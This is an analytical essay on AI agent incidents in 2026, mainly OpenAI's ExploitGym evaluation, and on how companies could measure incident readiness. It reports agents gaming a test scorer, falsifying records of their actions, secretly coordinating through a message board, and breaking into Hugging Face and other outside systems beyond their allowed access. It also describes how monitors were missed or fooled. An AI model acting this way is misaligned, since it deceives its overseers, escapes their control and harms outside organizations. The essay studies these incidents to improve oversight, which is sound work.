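That month OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. To see their full ability, it ran them in isolated environments without the safeguards that its customers' models have. Agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. OpenAI's technical report says they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this.

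The same report makes it possible to work out how much notice OpenAI had. The intervals below are in calendar days.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days before the intrusion | Days before the decisive alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents | 60 | 68 |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet without permission | 46 | 54 |
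| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and the evaluation continued | 14 | 22 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an internal service failed | 6 | 14 |
| 11 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began | 0 | 8 |
| 19 July | An alert led staff to stop the tests | | 0 |

The first row is a trace in the records, but people saw the next three signals at the time. Responders investigated the 27 June alert, traced it to ExploitGym, and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warnings, but "missed" is not quite right for the 27 June alert.

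Their decision is easier to understand because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so an alert about suspicious activity could look like a sign that the test was working. They would probably have worried more about a similar alert from the payroll system.

The 5 July response was more serious. After finding that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service, staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had found it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. They repaired the faults they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

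Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attacker had affected its data. OpenAI took another three days to work out that the attacker was probably its own agents.

The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. In that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July had also come on weekends. OpenAI's report does not discuss weekend staffing, but Hugging Face has changed its own alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure*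 (2026).

Once staff treated the problem as an emergency, they moved quickly. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 message-board repositories. They connected the activity to Hugging Face the same day and disclosed it on 21 July. As in the Iberian blackout, the recovery went better than the events before it. The longest delay was between when someone first noticed something and when anyone with authority understood it.

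### What the forecasts said

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) came closest to a prediction. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of these deployments to increase substantially in the coming months.

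METR published this assessment, which covered mid-February to mid-March, in May. By then, agents at one of the four companies had begun leaving messages for each other.

Whether the forecast came true depends on the definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI had started all of these agents, so they were authorized agents doing unauthorized work, which is not quite a rogue deployment. But hundreds of them cooperated for days without anyone in charge knowing, which is close to what METR was worried about. They also got back online within two days of the July rebuild. METR deserves a good deal of credit for getting the general direction right, though it called the outcome "plausible" and gave no probability, and one event could hardly have proved the forecast wrong.

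According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company. Events in July support this, since OpenAI connected the agents to Hugging Face within about a day of the decisive alert. But the agents hadn't needed to hide, because no one was actively investigating them for most of the preceding two months.

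METR had also found that companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which is a reason to monitor a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). OpenAI already monitored this reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that those monitors did not run on the evaluations in which the incident began. This was a different weakness from the one METR's researcher had tested, which was whether an agent could fool a monitor that was running.

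Even if METR's report is accurate, it can't be used to compare how ready companies were. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, and each company could withdraw silently before approving any of its non-public information for the report. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Readers of the public version could not have learned from it whether OpenAI was more exposed than Google, and they can't use a later incident to check whether METR would have ranked the two correctly.

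OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, did cover cybersecurity. The April 2025 version required safeguards before deployment if a model had "High" capability, but required them during development only if it had "Critical" capability. An unreleased model below "Critical" could therefore run without safeguards, including during the tests OpenAI used to find out how dangerous it was. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) accepted that the company needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

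Outside ratings were not much help either. The best known, the AI Safety Index from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gave OpenAI and Anthropic the joint top grade of C+ in December 2025, and Meta a D. All three later disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. This doesn't make the index wrong, since a C+ doesn't imply that a company is safe, but its ranking did not predict which companies would have incidents. Three companies are also far too few to test the index. And the number of incidents a company reports, like the number of reported Covid-19 deaths, depends partly on how thoroughly it looks for them.

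### A known danger in an unfamiliar form

Ajeya Cotra was one of three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, who went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the incident. She has since listed five things she had wrong when she started. She already knew from OpenAI's first announcement that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, so her list shows how much someone can fail to foresee even after learning the basic facts. The figures on the investigators' findings come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

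| | What Cotra had assumed | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few agents had escaped separately, or one had started several helpers | About 1,200 agents from separate runs used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Messages | Agents had occasionally come across each other's files | Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week |
| Purpose | The agents wanted to steal the answers | They already had a way to get the answers, and mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it |

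Her fourth surprise was that agents would risk failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The fifth was how much effort they put into falsifying the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them apparently small trials. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, but a human investigator would have read the same records.

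The general type of incident did not surprise specialists. METR had already found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, and its examples of overreach included breaking out of test environments. ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. In June, someone could have combined METR's findings with ExploitGym's warning and predicted that agents would cheat. It would have been much harder to predict that separate runs would form teams with coordinators and recruiters.

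As with the Japanese seawalls, the list included the hazard but not the route that led to it. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents. Hazard studies of chemical plants can miss such combinations too. The unusual element, messages from other agents, also appeared outside OpenAI. Within weeks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found an agent publicly offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task. Later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind.

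OpenAI also had trouble deciding what sort of problem it was dealing with. It concluded in its report that agents can behave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly" within the traditional categories of safety or security incident. Staff opened a security incident on 5 July, and treating the problem that way led them to ask how an intruder had gained access and how to close the hole. Specialists in model behavior might have asked why hundreds of agents were talking to each other, and whether they would do it again after the hole was closed.

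### What the others found when they looked

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into real organizations. One was the case in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

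The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic came across about seven months later, in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the first pass looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a completely different kind of failure.

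The three incidents in the first review involved six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 70,000 runs without an incident to rule out a rate that low. But Mythos 5 usually took harmful actions when Anthropic recreated its misconfigured test, so at least for that model, the situation was rare rather than the harmful behavior. Testers might have learned less from tens of thousands more ordinary runs than from a few runs of that test.

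Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic decided that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Anyone scoring a readiness measure against an incident should probably wait until the longer investigation is finished.

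In a similar case, CTV News reports that a Meta model hacked another company after a testing firm, Irregular, mistakenly gave the model internet access. Irregular had also built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. This is a common-cause failure like the one in Texas, but here the shared weakness was a supplier. Two AI companies could each have had a good record and a careful plan and still have depended on the same firm's network settings.

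AISI's case was different because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs, with the earliest on 25 July. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public project, but the volunteer refused.

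| | Time from the harmful activity to its discovery | How it came to light | Time from the alert to stopping the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | About 3 days | General security monitoring | All stopped within about an hour |
| OpenAI | 8 days | General security monitoring | First runs stopped after about 5½ hours |
| Anthropic | About 3 months for the earliest of the first three incidents, and about 7 months for the fourth | Searches of old records | No live alert |

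AISI did best on both measures, although the comparison makes it look more prepared than it was. OpenAI had announced its incident a week before AISI's alert, so the AISI staff who saw strange traffic had a recent reason to take it seriously. AISI also had only 122 runs to deal with, compared with OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents. And AISI was lucky that the agent gave itself away by using Tor, an anonymity network that security tools tend to watch for. An agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

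Four days after OpenAI's announcement, AISI still ran the test with open internet access. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

The testing itself was a blind spot for all three organizations. Anthropic's case is the most instructive because the company had done so much general preparation that spring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, blocking outbound traffic from the company's computing clusters by default, and stopping all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It then adds, "What this work missed was evaluations". A test full of invented companies looks harmless, so it is natural to leave it until last. A readiness score based on the money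 and staff Anthropic had committed would have been high in June, and in one sense deserved.

### How much outsiders could check

Nearly everything known about the missed signals at OpenAI comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood's investigation was independent in that they took no payment and reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. That period covers 18 of the 69 days from the first message to the decisive alert, inclusive. Almost all the transcripts they read came from its last seven days. The agreed scope did not cover whether the safeguards were effective or how well OpenAI had investigated.

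They spent six days on site instead of the planned two, and OpenAI gave them more data when they asked for it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where noted. They could not question the model that had led the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents whose work they describe as often unreliable. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice the agents they used lying, but could not rule it out.

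All of this was reasonable for a first attempt at studying how the agents behaved, which was METR and Redwood's aim. The most useful evidence for judging readiness would be the messages between the internal team, the on-call staff and the incident leaders from late May to 5 July, which would show an outsider who told whom, and in what words. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled those weeks.

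More incidents may remain undiscovered. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also turned a German wiki into a message board, where they shared tips on cheating in evaluations. OpenAI's August report did not have to cover the wiki because it was about a different incident. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more sites where agents had gathered. Outsiders were finding such sites without access to OpenAI's records, which suggests that nobody yet has a full count of these incidents to compare any readiness score with.

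### What OpenAI changed, and the cost

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. It claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the system after the incident, and had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding these behaviours, at least for its review of past runs. It reports no false-alarm rate alongside the claim.

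Anthropic ran the same kind of test on its own incidents, with a less favourable result. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a new monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's mistaken claim to be in a simulation. A monitor that has passed a test on agents that state their plans may do much worse with an agent that has wrongly concluded it is doing nothing wrong.

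An earlier alarm would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI already had an alarm 14 days before the breach, so its changes to escalation matter at least as much as the monitoring. The company is writing down which behaviours staff must report, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

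On 19 July, a 30-minute limit would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. On 27 June, it might have changed nothing, because staff established what was causing the alert and could have recorded it as "just the evaluation" well within half an hour. The rule does not specify whether an alert counts as a false alarm when the activity is real but somebody thinks it is harmless.

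Responding to the incidents took substantial time and computing power. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, partly because of separate evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power the model uses.

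Stopping one evaluation on 27 June would have caused little delay compared with that, but only if such alerts were uncommon. If each stop delays testing by one day and letting a real incident run delays it by 60, stopping is worthwhile when more than one alert in 60 is real. Staff should therefore have stopped the run if they had seen five similar alerts that month, but if they had seen 500 and all the others had turned out to be harmless, carrying on was defensible even though it went badly. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts staff saw that month.

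## What could an AI company measure now, and how could the measure be tested?

An AI company could easily keep a count of similar alerts. But governments and researchers now mostly ask these companies for plans, teams and reports, and little of what they ask for would produce that count.

### What companies have to do today

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or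 imminent risk" of it. Neither definition mentions a particular threat, so both can cover events that nobody listed in advance.

The agencies advise companies to score the severity of incidents and near misses, run drills, build ways to stop agents quickly, and work with independent auditors and evaluators. But they list severity scores as future work, so for now two companies could score the same event differently.

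Researchers had proposed similar steps earlier. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write escalation protocols and test them in regular exercises. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organization Apollo Research called for emergency response plans. They also rated 12 loss-of-control scenarios from 0 to 100 for severity and for persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. By their definitions, the Hugging Face break-in was probably a "deviation", the mildest of three categories.

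Developers' legal duties to report incidents are narrower than they sound. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control. But *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that the July incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York. Even for incidents above those thresholds, the laws require little more than a summary. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the July incident shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

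The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control. A 2025 draft also asked them to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) pointed out that the EU had not yet explained how to do this analysis or what information to use.

The newest commitments come from the White House accord of September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they have since agreed. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review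 its compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

One purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording comes close to covering unspecified surprises, but it leaves out what an auditor should count. The accord also doesn't define who may audit or what independence requires, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules. Still, a company could meet the commitment as written with a very narrow audit.

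| Source | Force | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Plans, drills and, if a company adopts a scale, severity scores |
| Somani and colleagues | Proposal | Escalation protocols and exercises |
| Stix and colleagues | Proposal | Emergency plans, and severity and persistence scores for scenarios |
| California's SB 53 | Law | A short report on each incident above the threshold |
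| EU code of practice | Guidance on meeting a law | Risk assessments and incident reports |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Control standards, an audit and a board review |

The few numbers in the last column measure how bad an event is, not how ready a company is for the next one.

An organization's documents can also be in order when its performance is poor. In August 2026 CISA published the results of red-team attacks on two organizations. *SOC Visibility Checklist After CISA Red Team Findings* (Sturdivant, 2026) reports that the attackers fully compromised both networks, but only one organization's defenders disrupted the attack early. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance website, reports that one organization had several security centres that could not see each other's tools, no procedure for escalation, and analysts with little authority. It argues that an assessor could still mark the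 standard controls for monitoring and incident handling as satisfied.

### Five measures that need no named threat

An AI company could start recording the following five measures without predicting what will go wrong. The examples are for an invented company.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to authority | Time from the first signal, such as an alert or a worried message, until it reaches somebody who can stop the work | Median of 45 minutes in ten unannounced tests |
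| Halting share | Share of running workloads that staff can stop within 15 minutes | 57 of 60 chosen at random (95%) |
| Detection rate | Share of harmless anomalies, inserted without notice, that staff or monitors report within a day | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Near misses | Number that staff report in a month | 10 |
| Findings fixed | Share of problems found in exercises that staff fix within 90 days | 12 of 16 (75%) |

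Measuring time to authority would have exposed the main weakness at OpenAI, where people noticed signals weeks before anyone with authority understood them. But if a company leaves out the signals that never reach the right person, it can look faster by losing more of them. Suppose seven of the ten test signals reached the right person after 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 60 and 90 minutes, and three never did. The median of the seven is 20 minutes. Counting the other three as longer than 90 minutes raises the median to 45 minutes.

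The halting share tests whether an emergency stop works in practice. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends "circuit-breakers" for accidental losses of control. These are automatic interventions, set up in advance and easy to reset, like trading halts on stock exchanges. The only sure way to find out how many workloads would stop is to try stopping some. If the company has 4,000 running, the three failures out of 60 suggest that about 200 would keep running, but the sample is small enough that the true number could be over 500. A random sample also can't include a workload missing from the company's records, such as a copy that an agent has started elsewhere.

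To measure the detection rate, testers might create anomalies by having a program send meaningless messages between two accounts with no reason to communicate, or contact an outside server they own. With 20 anomalies, a detection rate of 65% has a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 85%. With 100, the interval would be about 55% to 74%, which is precise enough to show a large improvement from one year to the next. As with flaws planted in models, a low rate is more informative than a high one.

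This measure matters partly because restricting agents may be easier for companies than noticing when the restrictions fail. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to lock systems down after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

The danger of inserting anomalies is that staff who know some strange events are tests may dismiss a real one as a test. OpenAI's staff already had that problem in June, when the suspicious activity came from a hacking evaluation. Testers can reduce the danger by waiting until staff have escalated an event before confirming that it was planted.

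The number of near misses is the hardest of the five to interpret, because a rise could mean more danger or better reporting. The detection rate can help to tell which. If a company's staff notice 65% of planted anomalies and report ten near misses, the company probably had about 15 (10 / 0.65). A second company that also reports ten, but notices only 4 of 20 planted anomalies, probably had about 50. This is Mills's error-seeding estimate again, so it works only if the planted anomalies resemble real near misses, but it is much better than comparing the reported counts alone, which would make the two companies look equally safe.

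The share of exercise findings fixed needs the least new equipment to measure, since companies that hold exercises should already have the findings. Almost four years after Exercise Cygnus, the UK government had addressed 8 of the exercise's 22 lessons, or 36%. The example company's 75% looks good by comparison, but the percentage doesn't reflect how serious the four unfixed problems are, and one of them could be an overloaded duty officer.

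These figures could help the board committees that the accord calls for. Occupational Health & Safety's *What Your Board Is Not Asking You* (2026) observes that the safety reports directors receive mostly list results and work done, and seldom reveal that a company is getting worse at preventing serious harm. An example would be a report of "no serious incidents and six exercises." Directors would learn more from seeing that time to authority had risen from 45 minutes to three hours.

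### How a company could improve its scores without becoming readier

Managers can damage any of these measures by making it a target. EHS Today's *To Address SIFs, Stop Spending 80% of the Time on 20%* (2026) says that too many workplace safety programmes still focus on keeping an injury rate low instead of protecting people.

A company could most easily inflate its results by announcing a drill in advance or holding it at ten on a Tuesday morning. Unannounced drills at random times would prevent this. A 40-hour working week covers 24% of the hours in a week, so about three-quarters of the drills would fall on nights and weekends, when all three of OpenAI's main alerts came. This would annoy staff, but a company would do better to hold few drills than to hold them all in office hours.

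A company could raise its halting share by counting thousands of small, harmless jobs and leaving out the one huge training run that nobody wants to interrupt. Reporting the share of computing power as well as the share of workloads would make this harder. The detection rate rises if monitors flag nearly everything, so the company should also report the number of false alarms per week. The rate also rises if testers plant obvious anomalies, which outsiders would have less reason to do. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders like these could plant anomalies too, and the resulting detection rate would let readers see whether the system was improving.

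Near misses are the easiest to redefine. Under the agencies' definition, somebody has to judge whether a risk was "reasonably foreseeable", and a manager who wants to report fewer near misses can decide that it wasn't. An agent's action also has to be uninstructed, which is debatable when a company tells its agents to hack one target and they hack another. If an attacker hides malicious instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so a company could lower its count by blaming attackers. An outsider could check for this by reclassifying a random sample of reports from before and after any change in the definition.

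A company can make its record of fixing exercise findings look better by writing down only problems it knows it can fix, or by counting a problem as fixed once somebody has written a policy about it. A better test is to repeat the part of the exercise that failed. If a duty officer was overwhelmed the first time and is overwhelmed again, for example, the finding remains open.

### Fixing the prediction before the event

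Even honest scores might be unrelated to how well companies cope with surprises. To find out, someone has to record the scores and choose how to judge the outcome before an event happens. After the summer's incidents, for example, someone could make either OpenAI or Anthropic look better by choosing which outcome to compare. OpenAI discovered its incident much sooner than Anthropic discovered its earliest ones, but OpenAI's agents got into more outside machines than the model in Anthropic's worst case.

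A workable agreement might be to measure the hours from an agent's first harmful action until staff stop it. An outsider would establish both times by searching every company's records in the same way, because companies that search harder find earlier actions and more incidents. The outsider would also note whether each incident was on the company's dated list of hazards, to separate surprises from familiar problems.

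Serious incidents may be too rare for this. A company that has none in a year has no recorded time to compare, and leaving it out could exclude the best performer or the one with the worst monitoring. Near misses are more common, so companies could learn faster by pooling records of them. Each record would include the first signal, who received it, when somebody with authority heard, and what kept the near miss from becoming a serious incident.

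Existing incident collections are not good enough for this purpose. The OECD's public monitor, whose entries include *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), works from news articles. These seldom cover near misses, because outsiders rarely learn of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* found that public databases of AI incidents do not systematically record what an investigator needs to identify causes. A government may eventually pool incident data. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists information sharing among the areas for future work.

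### How little five companies can show

Suppose five companies publish their times to authority, and a year later an outsider ranks them by how quickly they stopped a harmful event. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible rankings. If the published times have no predictive value, every ranking is equally likely, so the chance that it exactly matches the order they predict is 1 in 120. Four other rankings differ from the prediction only by swapping one neighbouring pair, such as the second and third companies, so the chance of doing at least that well by luck is 5 in 120.

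| Pairs in the wrong order, out of 10 | Number of rankings | Chance of doing at least this well by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 9 | 11.7% |
| 3 | 15 | 24.2% |

Researchers often treat a result as evidence only if luck would produce it less than 5% of the time. A measure would meet that standard if its scores got at most one pair wrong. A measure good enough to be useful to a regulator could easily fail. A worthless one could also pass, especially if companies publish several. If they published five independent, worthless measures, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 19%. Companies should therefore name their main measure in advance.

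Adding the sixth signatory of the accord would help a little, since scores for six companies could misorder two of 15 pairs and still meet the standard (the chance of doing as well by luck is 20 in 720). A second round of events would help more. Over two independent rounds with five companies, scores could misorder four of 20 pairs in total, and the chance of doing as well by luck would be only 2.7%. But the rounds are probably not independent. If the same company does well both times because it runs fewer agents, the second round mostly repeats the first.

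Comparing teams within companies may be a better use of the same year. Vogus and Sutcliffe could test their scale because 13 hospitals gave them 94 units to compare. If each AI company has 20 teams that run agents, five companies would provide 100 teams. A correlation must be about 0.88 to be distinguishable from chance with five companies, but only about 0.2 with 100 teams. The correlation between safety climate and later injuries was −0.24, which researchers could detect among 100 teams but would be very unlikely to detect among five companies. Teams in one company share managers and monitoring tools, so the 100 teams would provide less evidence than 100 independent ones. Comparing teams within a company also can't show whether its leaders would respond well, since every team has the same leaders.

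### Letting outsiders investigate

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

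METR wants investigators to find out how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned fixes address the cause. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

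Most of these questions are about why the models misbehaved. To validate a readiness measure, investigators would also need the staff's messages and the times of their decisions. Interviews alone would not be enough, because people who know how an incident ended tend to remember their doubts as clearer than they were.

A company can currently refuse all of this. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish as much as it did. In an article quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena write that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR. A narrower proposal, a bill from members of Congress, would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to security auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Representative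 Lieu's office.

Companies have understandable reasons to keep records private. Transcripts can reveal training methods to competitors and unrepaired weaknesses to attackers, and they can expose customers' or victims' data. They can also help people who want to sue or prosecute, and several attorneys general have shown an interest in the July incident. Giving records to an investigator also gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

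These are good reasons to restrict access to transcripts, but they apply much less to the five measures. A competitor learns almost nothing from a median of 45 minutes. A low detection rate is more sensitive because it could encourage an attacker, so a company might reasonably delay publishing it. It could give the score to its auditor in a sealed file and publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file, which would no longer match if anyone changed the score. The company would have to commit to opening the file on a fixed date, because otherwise it could choose what to reveal and outsiders would mostly see the scores that had turned out to be right.
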